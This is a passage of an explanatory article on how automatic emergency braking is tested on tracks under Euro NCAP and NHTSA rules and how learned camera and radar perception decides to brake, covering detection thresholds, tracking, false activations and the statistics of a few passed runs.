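# Fixed test scenarios and learned perception in vehicle safety evaluation

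## How automatic braking is tested on a track

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car by itself when a collision looks imminent. Sensors, usually a camera and a radar, scan the road ahead, and software uses their signals to determine whether the car is about to hit something. If the driver does nothing, the brakes come on, and the car either stops in time or hits at a lower speed. Many cars also sound an alarm a little earlier, called a forward collision warning. AEB is now standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to the head of the country's road safety regulator, quoted in FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

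Nobody can try out automatic braking in a showroom, so outside bodies test it on closed tracks. Some are consumer programmes that publish ratings, and others are regulators that decide what a maker may sell. Euro NCAP, a non-profit organisation, awards stars to cars sold in Europe. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) both writes the federal safety standards and runs a separate five-star rating programme, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

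No law requires a manufacturer to score well in Euro NCAP's tests. A car that brakes late loses points, and perhaps a star, but can stay on sale. Even so, *Simulations on Consumer Tests* (Berger, Block and colleagues, 2015), co-written by several Volkswagen engineers, treats a top rating as something a manufacturer needs. A legal minimum, by contrast, is a single threshold, and a manufacturer may not sell a new car that falls below it.

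The American requirements come from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), or FMVSS 127. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that one reason was the systems' difficulty at high speeds and in low light during preliminary rating tests of model year 2025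 cars. NHTSA is thus using its rating tests as evidence of what its rule can reasonably require. The extension is still only a proposal, although some trade headlines reported it as settled.

### One run, step by step

The vehicle under test is the car whose response engineers are measuring. The test target is the soft dummy car, pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist that stands in for a real road user. A scenario is a described traffic situation, such as a pedestrian crossing from the near side (the kerb side). In a concrete scenario, every parameter has a single fixed value, so that a crew can run it.

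That near-side crossing is one of the scenarios in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), whose current version dates from July. An adult dummy walks at 5 km/h into the path of a car travelling at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h, by day or by night. The planned impact point is the place on the car's front that would hit the dummy if the car didn't brake, given as a percentage of the car's width from the near-side edge. For example, in the daytime run at 40 km/h with a planned impact point of 25%, an unbraked car would hit the dummy a quarter of the way across its front from that edge.

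The crew begins with a new car on new tyres of the original make. They load it so that the driver, instruments and ballast together weigh 200 kg, and they bed in the brakes with twenty stops from 56 km/h and three harder ones from 72 km/h. If the manufacturer asks, they also drive the car up to 100 km on ordinary roads before testing to calibrate the sensors. If drivers can choose how early the AEB reacts, the crew uses the middle setting.

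Next come the surroundings. The track has to be dry, paved and close to level, with a friction coefficient of at least 0.9. The air must be between 5 and 40 °C, with no rain or snow falling, visibility above 1 km and wind below 10 metres per second. Daylight must exceed 2,000 lux and fall evenly, without strong shadows other than those of the car and the dummy, and the crew may not drive towards or away from direct sun. Nothing that could disturb the sensors may stand within 5 metres of either side of the car's path, or within 20 metres beyond the place where the test ends. Manhole covers and reflective studs count as disturbances, and so do bridges and overhead signs. Behind the dummy there should be more test track, a plain fence, vegetation or sky, with no shiny surfaces and no outlines shaped like the target. It is a very empty street. (At night the crew works under prescribed lighting,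 with the car's headlights dipped.)

During a run, a steering robot holds the car on its line and a controller holds its speed, while a low platform carries the dummy across the car's path. The crew synchronises the two movements so that the car and dummy would meet at the planned impact point. The test starts half a second after the dummy has finished accelerating. The run counts only if every quantity below stays within its limits from then until the car brakes or warns.

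| Quantity | Permitted range in the 40 km/h run |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 40.0 to 41.0 km/h |
| Car's sideways distance from its path | at most 5 cm |
| Rate at which the car turns (yaw) | at most 1 degree per second |
| Rate at which the steering wheel turns | at most 15 degrees per second |
| Speed of the dummy | 4.8 to 5.2 km/h |
| Dummy's sideways distance from its path | at most 5 cm |
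| Dummy's sideways speed | at most 0.15 metres per second |

Once automatic emergency braking (AEB) has slowed the car by 5 km/h, the accelerator must be released. Nobody touches the brake or the clutch. The run ends when the car stops, the car hits the dummy, or the dummy has left the car's path.

The planned impact point mostly sets how much time the car has. A dummy due to meet the front of a 1.8-metre-wide car at 25% of its width walks only 45 cm into the car's path before impact, which takes about 0.3 seconds. At 75%, it is in the path for a full second. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, the car can decelerate at roughly 8.8 m/s², so it needs 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h, a distance it would otherwise cover in 0.63 seconds. Engineers measure this time as time to collision, the seconds left before impact if neither party changes speed or course. To avoid the 25% collision, the car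 must be braking fully at a time to collision of 0.63 seconds from 40 km/h, or 0.94 seconds from 60 km/h. The dummy is still beside the car's path at that moment, so a system that waited for it to step in front of the car would brake too late to avoid the collision at either speed.

Instruments record the position of the car and the dummy to 3 cm, their speed to 0.1 km/h and their acceleration to 0.1 m/s², at least 100 times a second, using the same satellite clock for both. To determine when braking began, the laboratory finds the first point in the acceleration record where the car slows at more than 3 m/s², then works back to where the deceleration first passed 1 m/s². It also uses the recorded data to determine the impact speed, which is the car's speed when a line defined by seven points across its front meets an imaginary box around the dummy.

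The impact speed determines the run's colour, and the colour determines its share of the points: all of them for green, three quarters for yellow, half for orange, a quarter for brown and none for red. The bands depend on the test speed. At 60 km/h, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red anything faster. A car that slows from 60 to 15 km/h before it hits the dummy therefore earns half the points.

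To score any points, the system must switch itself on at the start of every journey, and it must warn or brake from 10 km/h upwards, by day and by night, when the planned impact point is 75%. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test run at 40 km/h or more, its manufacturer must submit a dossier showing that false activations (braking when there is no real danger) are rare in ordinary driving. Euro NCAP may check this on the track, but it awards points only for situations in which the car should brake.

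### What the dummy has to be

The car's sensors must register a test target as a person, yet the car must be able to run it over at speed without hurting anyone. For pedestrians, Euro NCAP relies on a specification in *Road vehicles* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers a walking adult with the dimensions of a median man and a running child of six or seven.

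The dummy's skin has to be matt and skin-coloured for the camera, and its clothes have to be loose but not flutter. ISO recommends a long-sleeved top and trousers in different, non-reflective colours, and suggests a black T-shirt and blue jeans.

Matching a person's radar reflection takes more work, because foam and fabric do not reflect radio waves as a human body does. The dummy must have a similar radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object sends a radar signal back. The maker measures real people at each radar frequency in use, sets upper and lower limits around those measurements, and checks that the dummy's reflection stays between them. A walking person's legs also swing towards and away from the radar at different speeds from the trunk, which produces a recognisable spread of frequencies in the echo (the micro-Doppler effect). A dummy with moving legs therefore has to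 swing them as a person would. The platform underneath should be transparent or road-coloured, with radar-absorbing material at the mounting, and the shoes should hang no more than 25 mm above the ground. ISO also forbids the dummy to levitate or to move its legs while staying in place.

The ISO standard makes body heat optional for test dummies. The dummies in common use when ISO published the standard did not imitate it, so they could not fairly test a car that relied on a thermal camera.

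The targets are soft because a car with a bad braking system hits them in every test, and a car with a middling one hits them in many. ISO asks that a collision at 60 km/h cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car, and that the crew be able to reassemble the dummy on the spot with hand tools. Larkin (2026), in *Euro NCAP approves full suite of AB Dynamics ADAS targets*, cites the supplier as saying that one recent child dummy has its leg motors encased in foam so that no hard part can strike the car.

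The dummies also have to be alike. If one laboratory's dummy returned a stronger radar signal than another's, a car could gain or lose points by the choice of laboratory. Euro NCAP therefore allows only the targets on its approved list. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked for NHTSA how alike the dummies are in practice. They stood one adult and one child dummy on a platform and drove a robotic cart with two car radars towards them, from 40 metres away to 4, in ten sessions, taking the dummies apart and rebuilding them in between. With their more up-to-date method, the adult's readings from the side stayed within ISO's sample limits over the whole approach, in every session and on both radars. When the adult faced the radar, the results varied, and in one session only 35% of one radar's readings fell within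 the limits. The child's readings varied from every angle. Readings from metal calibration objects hardly changed, so Rossman and colleagues attributed the variation to the dummies themselves. A car sees a crossing pedestrian from the side, so the results are fairly reassuring for crossing tests with the adult dummy, but less so for those with the child. The dummies stood still throughout, legs included, so the study doesn't show how consistent their readings are in motion.

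### From four cases to a grid

When Euro NCAP began assessing automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2014, the only target was the rear of a car. Berger and colleagues describe three test scenarios. In the first, the test vehicle drove towards a stationary car at 10 to 50 km/h, in steps of 10 km/h. After a collision, the crew reduced the speed by 5 km/h and continued in steps of 5 km/h. In the second, the car ahead moved at a steady 20 km/h. In the third, both cars travelled at 50 km/h, 12 or 40 metres apart, and the one in front slowed at 2 or 6 m/s², with all four combinations tested.

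Over the years, Euro NCAP added tests with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, as well as turning, crossing, reversing and head-on situations. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, gives an insider account of this history. The four cases with a braking car ahead have since grown to 77, covering eleven speed combinations at seven impact points each. No laboratory can run that many tests for every model, so Euro NCAP arranged the cases in a grid and divided the work between the carmaker and the testers.

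The grid for the near-side adult crossing combines six speeds with five impact points (10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%), giving thirty concrete scenarios. These fall into a standard range for the basic level of performance and an extended range for harder cases, such as higher speeds or a smaller overlap between car and target. Roughly 80% of the points for frontal collisions come from the standard range, 10% from the extended range, and 10% from robustness layers, introduced in 2026, which are controlled changes to the standard run.

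Before testing begins, the maker gives Euro NCAP a predicted colour for every cell, with or without simulations to support it. To compute the provisional score from these predictions, Euro NCAP adds up the cells' shares, divides by the number of cells and multiplies by the points available. If a standard range had 18 cells, with 12 predicted green and 6 yellow, the shares would add up to 16.5. The daytime near-side crossing is worth half a point in the standard range, so the maker would provisionally get 0.46. That is out of 60 in the protocol, so no single scenario decides a car's rating. In the extended range every colour except red counts in full, but a maker with less than half of the cells gets no points.

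Then Euro NCAP draws cells at random and the laboratory drives them: three from the standard range and two from the extended range for each pedestrian scenario. It leaves out cells for which the maker predicted red. A run passes if the car does as well as its maker predicted or better. Because results differ somewhat between laboratories, and between tracks and simulations, the impact speed may miss the predicted band by 2 km/h. (After a miss without a robustness layer, the maker may pay for extra runs.)

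A maker loses points when its predictions are wrong. If two of the three standard-range checks agree with the prediction, the maker keeps 67% of the score for that range. If only one agrees, a maker that relied on simulations keeps 33%, and one that only claimed the result keeps none. A maker that is unsure about a cell therefore has reason to predict a worse colour for it.

Spot checks cover only 30 of the 156 grid cells in the six pedestrian crossing scenarios (an adult from the near side, an adult from the far side and a child from behind parked cars, each by day and by night). The routine draw excludes cells that involve driving two cars at each other head-on, because these tests endanger people and equipment. For those cases, Euro NCAP picks cells at random and the maker supplies simulations or its own track data.

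### The case for fixed tests

There are good reasons for all these tolerances, and any alternative has to do as well by the same criteria.

The basic requirement for a track test is repeatability, which is how closely the results of the same test at the same laboratory agree. Testers also want reproducibility, which is the same agreement between different laboratories. Palao and colleagues name both as conditions that Euro NCAP tried to preserve each time it added scenarios. Without them, a score means little and makers can't be compared fairly. If one car met the dummy under an overcast sky and its rival met it against a low sun, part of the difference between their scores would be due to the weather.

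A fixed test also gives a maker clear grounds to challenge a result. Its engineers may be present while the laboratory prepares the car and may ask for corrections to the set-up, but they may not touch anything that affects the result. If they and the laboratory disagree, the Euro NCAP secretariat decides. The recorded data can settle a complaint that the car was doing 41.3 km/h or that the dummy was 8 cm off its line. The consequences are greater under American law, where makers certify their own cars and cannot sell one that does not comply, so every party needs to know exactly which test would prove non-compliance. This helps explain why NHTSA's proposal of November 2026, as FenderBender notes, deals with permitted test speed tolerances as well as the deadline.

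Cost is another reason to use fixed scenarios. Each run requires a track, robots, a dummy and dry weather. A crew that knows the scenarios in advance can plan accordingly, and a few runs are enough for a comparison if nothing else changes between them.

Manufacturers are probably most persuaded by the argument that engineers need to know the tests in advance, because they settle a car's design years before it goes on sale. NHTSA had planned to include pedestrian automatic emergency braking and other features in its star ratings for model year 2026. The trade group for the big carmakers complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures, and in 2025 NHTSA delayed the change by a year, The Spokesman-Review reported. Engineers cannot design a car to pass a test whose procedures are unpublished, though the complaint can also be read as stalling by the industry.

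### What "deterministic" means here

Tests of this kind are deterministic in the sense that the tester fixes the inputs in advance: the speed, the path, the dummy, the light and the impact point. The car may still respond differently when a test is repeated. The cells to drive are selected at random, but the tests remain deterministic because every input within each cell is fixed.

The inputs are fixed only to within tolerances, and variation within those tolerances can be enough to change a result. Berger and colleagues simulated the 25 km/h run at a stationary car under the 2014 rules, using an emergency braking algorithm whose inner workings they could not see. They varied only the speed, up to 25.8 km/h, and the path, by up to 10 cm to either side, so every run would have been valid under the rules. On a perfectly straight path, the car stopped in time from 25.0 km/h, but from 25.8 km/h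 it hit the stationary car at 6.35 km/h. Weaving within the limits caused an impact at 4.8 km/h in the 25.0 km/h run, but reduced the impact speed to 3.76 km/h in the 25.8 km/h run. The exact figures do not carry over to real cars, because the study simulated a single algorithm and assumed a rather gentle deceleration of 3.5 m/s². Euro NCAP now allows the car only 5 cm to either side on a straight approach, though the speed tolerance is still 1 km/h.

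Fixing the approach also assumes that the car will keep going until the emergency begins. This suits AEB, which acts when the driver has failed to react, but it suits a self-driving car much less well. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put a driverless Waymo through an earlier version of Euro NCAP's tests. In the scenario with a child behind parked cars, the Waymo's sensors detected the dummy before the parked cars hid it, so the car slowed early and the planned emergency never happened. The engineers had to park two more vehicles in the way and put objects underneath them to hide the dummy, and even then the car did not hit it. If the test had prescribed the car's speed and path, it would have measured how well the car followed them and left out the early slowing that avoided the emergency.

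Palao and colleagues at Euro NCAP write that an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system tuned to a narrow set of test conditions can score well and still perform worse when those conditions change in small, realistic ways. Test laboratories had seen cars behave inconsistently after minor deviations. The software learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, and its success varies with clothing, light, background and timing. The standard test holds these nearly constant, so a few successful runs cover very little of what the car will meet on the road.

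## How a learned perception system decides to brake

Learned perception is software trained on examples to turn sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. People first mark the pedestrians, cars and bicycles in a large collection of images. A training program then adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's output matches those marks as closely as possible, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The numbers stop changing when the maker releases the software, and from then on the network is an ordinary but very long calculation.

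To decide whether to brake, the car uses further software that works out from the list of objects whether a collision is imminent. Engineers usually write this software by hand as a set of rules.

### From image to brake command

Carmakers rarely publish their braking software, but *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a camera-only emergency brake, built for a simulated driving competition, in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

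A detector (the network that finds objects) processes the newest front-camera image ten times a second and draws boxes around what it finds. Each box has a class, such as person or car, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores 0.5 or less, so for that frame it ignores a pedestrian whose box scores 0.49.

An image doesn't contain distances, so the software has to infer them. It assumes the road is flat and calculates the distance to the bottom edge of the box, where the object should be touching the road. It then picks the nearest object within 1.3 metres of the middle of the car's planned path. It estimates the closing speed from how the gap has shrunk over the last second, which requires at least six measurements. If the detector misses the object once, the count starts again, so one bad frame can disable the brake for more than half a second.

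The last step is to determine when to brake. The software subtracts two distances from the gap: a safety margin of 2.5 metres, and the distance the car will close in 0.4 seconds, to allow for delays. If the remaining gap is g and the closing speed is c, the car has to slow at c²/(2g) to avoid the collision. The software applies the brakes once this required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², roughly a third of full braking. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, braking starts 40 metres away, nearly 3 seconds before the car would hit it.

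Most cars on sale also have a radar, which measures distance and closing speed directly from the delay and frequency shift of the echo but gives only a rough idea of what the object is. Combining several sensors is called sensor fusion. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the radar detects a possible object and the software checks only the matching patch of the camera image. The car brakes if the patch scores high enough, the object is 3 to 25 metres away, and the time to collision, less a one-second allowance, is under 2.5 seconds. Because all three conditions must hold, an echo from a manhole cover should not stop the car, but the car will also not brake for a pedestrian who fails the camera check, even if the radar echo is clear.

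*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) uses a much later trigger. The researchers, who work at the large braking-system supplier Bosch, simulated collisions at junctions. Their automatic brake activates only when less than 1.25 seconds remain before the collision, braking can be delayed no longer, and the driver could no longer steer clear. It stays off while the driver is accelerating. Once activated, it brakes at 9 m/s².

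### A worked example at 50 km/h

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. Braking at 9 m/s², it needs 10.7 metres to stop, and a delay of 0.2 seconds between the trigger and full braking adds 2.8 metres. (Zimmermann and colleagues allow 0.12 seconds for the brakes to respond, then 0.2 seconds for the braking force to build up. The build-up adds about as much distance as another 0.1 seconds without brakes.) The trigger must therefore come 13.5 metres before the pedestrian, at a time to collision of 0.97 seconds. For speed v, deceleration a and delay t, the time to collision at the trigger is v/(2a) + t.

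Triggering the brakes even slightly late raises the impact speed sharply, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If the trigger comes 0.1 seconds late, which is one frame in the camera system above, the car hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h. If it comes 0.2 seconds late, the impact speed is 25 km/h.

In Euro NCAP's near-side crossing with a planned impact point of 25%, the dummy is still 90 cm outside the car's path at the trigger, so the software must predict where the dummy will be a second later. If it estimates the walking speed at 3 km/h instead of 5 km/h, it will predict that the dummy will still be 9 cm outside the path when the car arrives, and it won't brake.

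Hiratsuka and colleagues' camera system does not predict sideways movement. In one set of 150 simulated scenes, their car caused 12 collisions even with the emergency brake switched on. Six involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side, which entered the 1.3-metre corridor too late or not at all.

The calculation also assumes a dry road. If the software assumes a deceleration of 9 m/s² but the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², the car in the example hits the pedestrian at 41 km/h. Zimmermann and colleagues list unexpectedly low friction among the reasons automatic braking can fail to prevent a crash.

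### Confirmation over several frames

A detector of this kind scores each image on its own, so an object in plain view can score above the threshold in one frame and below it in the next. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on object detection in video, calls this detector flicker. A tracker smooths it out by linking detections from frame to frame. Typically, a new object starts as tentative and becomes confirmed after several detections, and only confirmed objects reach the braking rules. A badly designed tracker can make flicker worse. If it deletes a confirmed object after one missed detection, the object returns as tentative and is missing from the output until it has been detected several more times.

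Suppose the tracker confirms an object if the detector finds it in at least three of five frames. If the chance of detection in each frame is p, and detections are independent across frames, the chance of confirmation is 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵.

| Detection rate per frame | Chance of confirmation in five frames |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 16% |

If a detector recognizes a pedestrian in 90% of frames, confirmation reduces the chance of missing the pedestrian to less than 1%, provided that misses in different frames are independent. They usually aren't, because something that makes a pedestrian hard to detect, such as dark clothing, affects all five frames.

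Now suppose that one pedestrian in ten wears dark clothes. The detector finds these pedestrians in 45% of frames and the others in 95%, so the average is still 90%. Only 94% of pedestrians now reach three detections in five frames, even if the frames are independent for each pedestrian. Failures are seven times as common as in the first calculation, and almost all of them involve people in dark clothes. Using more frames doesn't help these people. If the software requires 6 detections in 11 frames, their chance of confirmation falls from 41% to 37%.

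Partial cover has the same effect on neighbouring frames. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) shows a pedestrian walking behind roadside plants in frames 7 to 11. A network without memory missed the pedestrian in frames 7 and 9. A network that also used earlier frames still missed the pedestrian in frame 8. The first network would have barely passed a test that required detection in three of five frames. If the count restarted after every miss, it would have reached only two by frame 11.

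A perception system's output can be steady and still be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic sign recognition, measures how often a sign's label stays the same from one frame to the next, and notes that a system that gives a sign the same wrong label in every frame scores 100%.

### Misses and false activations

Every threshold in the chain trades missed objects against false activations. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured how often eight detectors missed pedestrians, using street images from 31 European cities with about 195,000 pedestrians. When the confidence threshold was raised from 0.25 to 0.75, the share missed by YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, rose from 20% to 62%. The share missed by a version of Cascade R-CNN trained for pedestrians rose only from 6% to 11%.

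With a lower threshold, the system detects more pedestrians but also keeps more boxes with nobody in them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calls these ghost detections and argues that they disrupt an automated car much more than a second box around a real person does. Standard detection scores count both as the same kind of error.

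Ghosts matter because emergencies are rare. At ten frames a second, an hour's drive produces 36,000 images. If one image in 10,000 contained a ghost in the car's path, a system that reacted to single frames would brake unnecessarily three or four times an hour. Requiring a detection in three frames out of five would almost eliminate these false alarms if ghosts came and went at random, but they can also have lasting causes. Hiratsuka and colleagues traced most of the false braking they studied to cars parked along the kerb. When the camera views such a car at an angle, the lower corners of its box stick out beyond the wheels and overlap the planned path in many consecutive frames.

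They then replayed recordings of 41 frontal collisions and 62 runs without incident, using various brake settings. The table gives the loosest setting, the strictest, and the one they chose.

| Settings | Collisions with braking at least 1 second before impact (of 41) | Incident-free runs with braking (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest: wide corridor, whole edge of the box, four measurements | 36 | 38 |
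| Chosen: narrower corridor, middle of the edge only, six measurements | 29 | 19 |
| Strictest: as chosen, with a smaller safety margin and a higher trigger | 24 | 15 |

The chosen settings halved the needless braking at the price of seven timely responses. The narrower corridor is also why the brake reacted too late, or not at all, to the obstacles 2 metres to the side. (The team tuned the settings on the same scenes that it later used to test the brake, so the results probably flatter it.)

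In the driving simulation, the car caused a collision in an average of 34 out of 150 scenes without the brake and 11 with it. But in the first set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle rear-ended the car rose from 15 to 25. The competition doesn't penalise a car for being hit from behind, so braking early was worthwhile there, but the extra rear-end collisions would make it dangerous on a real road.

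A carmaker therefore has good reason to demand more evidence before the car brakes hard. Each extra frame improves the estimates of position and speed, and the driver or the pedestrian may react in the meantime. Zimmermann and colleagues note that full-force braking has to meet strict functional safety requirements, because braking at the wrong moment can itself cause a crash. They treat braking at up to 4 m/s² as exempt from these requirements, so a two-stage system can brake gently on weaker evidence (in their case, radio messages from other vehicles) and fully only when the car's own sensors confirm the danger.

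Waiting to brake does the most harm at high speed. With the settings Zimmermann and colleagues use, a trigger 1.25 seconds before impact is too late to stop for a stationary obstacle if the car is traveling faster than about 65 km/h. At 100 km/h, the trigger has to come 1.7 seconds before impact, when the driver may still intend to steer around the obstacle. Euro NCAP's points reward early braking, and only the dossier on false activations discourages it.

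### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Engineers call learned perception probabilistic for three quite different reasons, and it is easy to mix them up when arguing about tests.

The network outputs scores that look like probabilities, but a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of boxes with that score contain a person. Different detectors' scores also don't share a scale. When the same change of threshold was applied to YOLOv12-S and Cascade R-CNN, it tripled one detector's misses and nearly doubled the other's. A frozen network normally gives the same image the same score every time.

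Another reason is that nominally equal runs differ. Speed, path and daylight vary a little within the permitted limits, and the timing of the camera's images varies too. If the camera takes ten images a second, a car doing 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between them, so the last useful image may show the dummy at 13.6 metres in one run and at 14.8 in the next. This randomness on the track means that the network receives different pixels when the crew repeats the test.

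Finally, the failure probability is the chance that the system fails in a situation drawn from a stated distribution. It makes sense even if nothing in the software is random. A frozen network either always passes or always fails a given situation, and the failure probability is the share of situations it fails, with each weighted by how often it occurs in that distribution.

In the clothing example, the tracker failed to confirm 6% of pedestrians when one in ten wore dark clothes. If three in ten did, the same software would fail to confirm 18%. A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the traffic, weather and people it refers to. Nobody can list every situation the system could meet, so engineers have to estimate the rate from a sample, as a pollster does with voters who have already made up their minds. This is why even a fully deterministic network needs statistical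 evaluation.

### Why small changes can have large effects

Training fits the network to its examples but doesn't guarantee how it will perform on images that differ from them. In *AegisBench* (2026), a study of aerial search-and-rescue images, one detector still found 45% of the people after mild artificial darkening, while another found none in the same images. The darkened images still contained usable information, so the difference lay in the detectors. These figures don't carry over to street scenes, because people photographed from the air appear tiny.

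For street scenes, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found smaller but consistent differences. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate for pedestrians seen from the side was 3 percentage points higher than for those facing the car, and 6 points higher than for those with their backs to it. This matters because pedestrians crossing the road are usually side-on to the car. Hiding a joint of the lower body, as a parked car might, raised the miss rate by 21 points on average. Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences, because the detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common in these images.

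Weather can have the same effect. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They required the average score of five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and to stay at or above that level. Fog and low sun harmed detection most, and distance and partial cover made it worse. A later drop in the score is also dangerous, because it could make the car stop braking after it has begun.

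A network may also come to rely on an object's surroundings. If most of the cars in its training images are on roads, the road becomes part of the evidence for a car. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested this with five detectors on everyday photographs. They kept each object's appearance the same and replaced the background with a different real scene. Depending on the detector, missed objects rose by 90 to 227% and total detections fell by 31 to 44%. For most of the missed objects, the detectors produced no usable candidate at all, so a lower score threshold would not have recovered them. Training on images with altered objects and backgrounds recovered only part of the loss.

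Even the position of an object in the image can affect detection. Many networks shrink the image in stages by merging neighbouring pixels on a fixed grid, and others, called vision transformers, cut it into square patches. When a pedestrian moves by a pixel, the network groups different pixels together. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) reported that several detectors of the time performed poorly under shifts of a single pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) reports that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than the older convolutional networks.

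On average, an object's position in the image has only a modest effect on accuracy. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran a network on street scenes with its patch grid in four different positions and averaged the results, which raised a standard accuracy score from 52.90 to only 53.53 out of 100. Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that moving an object did much less harm than rotating or shrinking it. A shift of a few pixels can still determine whether the system detects a pedestrian who scores 0.52, though it will rarely hide one who scores 0.95.

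### Between two tested speeds

On a dry track, a car with good brakes stops from 40 km/h in about 7 metres and from 60 km/h in about 16. An engineer who has measured both distances can be confident that the car will stop from 50 km/h in about 11 metres, because the same simple physics applies throughout the range.

A learned perception system that passes at two speeds is likely to pass at a speed between them, but it could still fail there because it receives different images at each speed. With the braking figures from the worked example, the system has to trigger braking when the dummy is 9 metres away at 40 km/h, 13.5 metres away at 50 km/h and 19 metres away at 60 km/h. At each distance, the dummy appears at a different size and covers different pixels against a different part of the background. The frames are also captured at different moments in the approach.

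*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes an image classifier whose accuracy peaked when the shift of the image matched the network's internal grid, and dipped in between. A tester who tried only shifts of 0 and 2 pixels would have seen two good results and missed the bad one at 1. Background can produce the opposite pattern. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detection worked best when the object was moderately typical of its surroundings, and worse when it was very unusual or very typical there.

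Interpolating between tested distances is safer for average results than for single runs, because the miss rate over thousands of pedestrians will probably change fairly smoothly with distance. In a single run, a slightly lower detection score can make the system brake late or not at all, because the score must pass a threshold in enough frames before the system brakes.

Hand-written rules also have thresholds and fail near them in much the same way. In the simulations by Berger and colleagues, weaving within the permitted limits made the impact worse at one speed and milder at another. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) tested a deterministic rule, meant for laser scanner data, that usually brakes only after a danger has persisted over two or three scans. With a braking car ahead, it missed 75 of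 140,292 cases. All 75 were slow approaches in which the measures of danger stayed below their thresholds until contact. A tester who had seen the rule succeed at higher speeds would hardly have expected it to fail at lower ones. When a small object crossed the path, the rule missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions and had a false braking rate of 1.12%.

Engineers can read a written braking rule, work out the conditions under which it does not trigger braking, and then change a threshold or add a case. This is rarely possible in practice with a learned system, which has millions of trained numbers, so engineers have to find the gaps by testing it in more situations.

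### When one network does the driving

The systems described so far produce a list of objects midway through the chain, which engineers can compare with what was on the road. End-to-end driving networks produce no such list. The network that Hiratsuka and colleagues trained takes two camera images, the car's recent motion and a point on the route, and outputs acceleration and steering for the next 2.5 seconds. It gives engineers no bounding boxes or explicit time to collision to inspect. If the car hits something, they can't tell from the output whether the network failed to register the obstacle or registered it and planned badly. In 64% of the frontal collisions without the emergency brake, the network's last plan contained no braking.

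When the researchers replaced the camera images with black ones, the planned position after 2.5 seconds was off by 1.56 metres on average, compared with 1.02 metres with normal images. Most of the time, a car can apparently do fairly well by carrying on as before, so a good average can hide a failure to react when someone steps into the road.

This network also builds each plan from random noise, so the same input can lead to different plans. That is real randomness inside the software, which a frozen detector doesn't have. In two sets of runs through the same 150 scenes, the car caused collisions in 35 scenes the first time and 33 the second. (The sets ran on different computers, so chance may not account for all of the difference.)

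In a modular system, an engineer can adjust the balance between misses and false activations by changing a threshold. In an end-to-end network, that balance depends on the training, and there may be no single number to adjust. Hiratsuka and colleagues regained an adjustable number by adding the rule-based brake on top of the network.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested four end-to-end networks in simulated critical situations, chosen so that a safe response always existed. All four had accidents or broke traffic rules, as did four modular systems in an earlier study that used the same method. When a modular system fails, though, an engineer can at least check whether the other vehicle was on its list of detected objects.

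## What a few passed runs prove

When a crew repeats a test and records only whether the car hit the dummy, each run is either a pass or a fail. If the car fails each run with probability p, and the runs don't influence one another, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1−p)^n. A car that fails one run in ten therefore passes three in a row 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). A car that fails half its runs still passes three in a row one time in eight.

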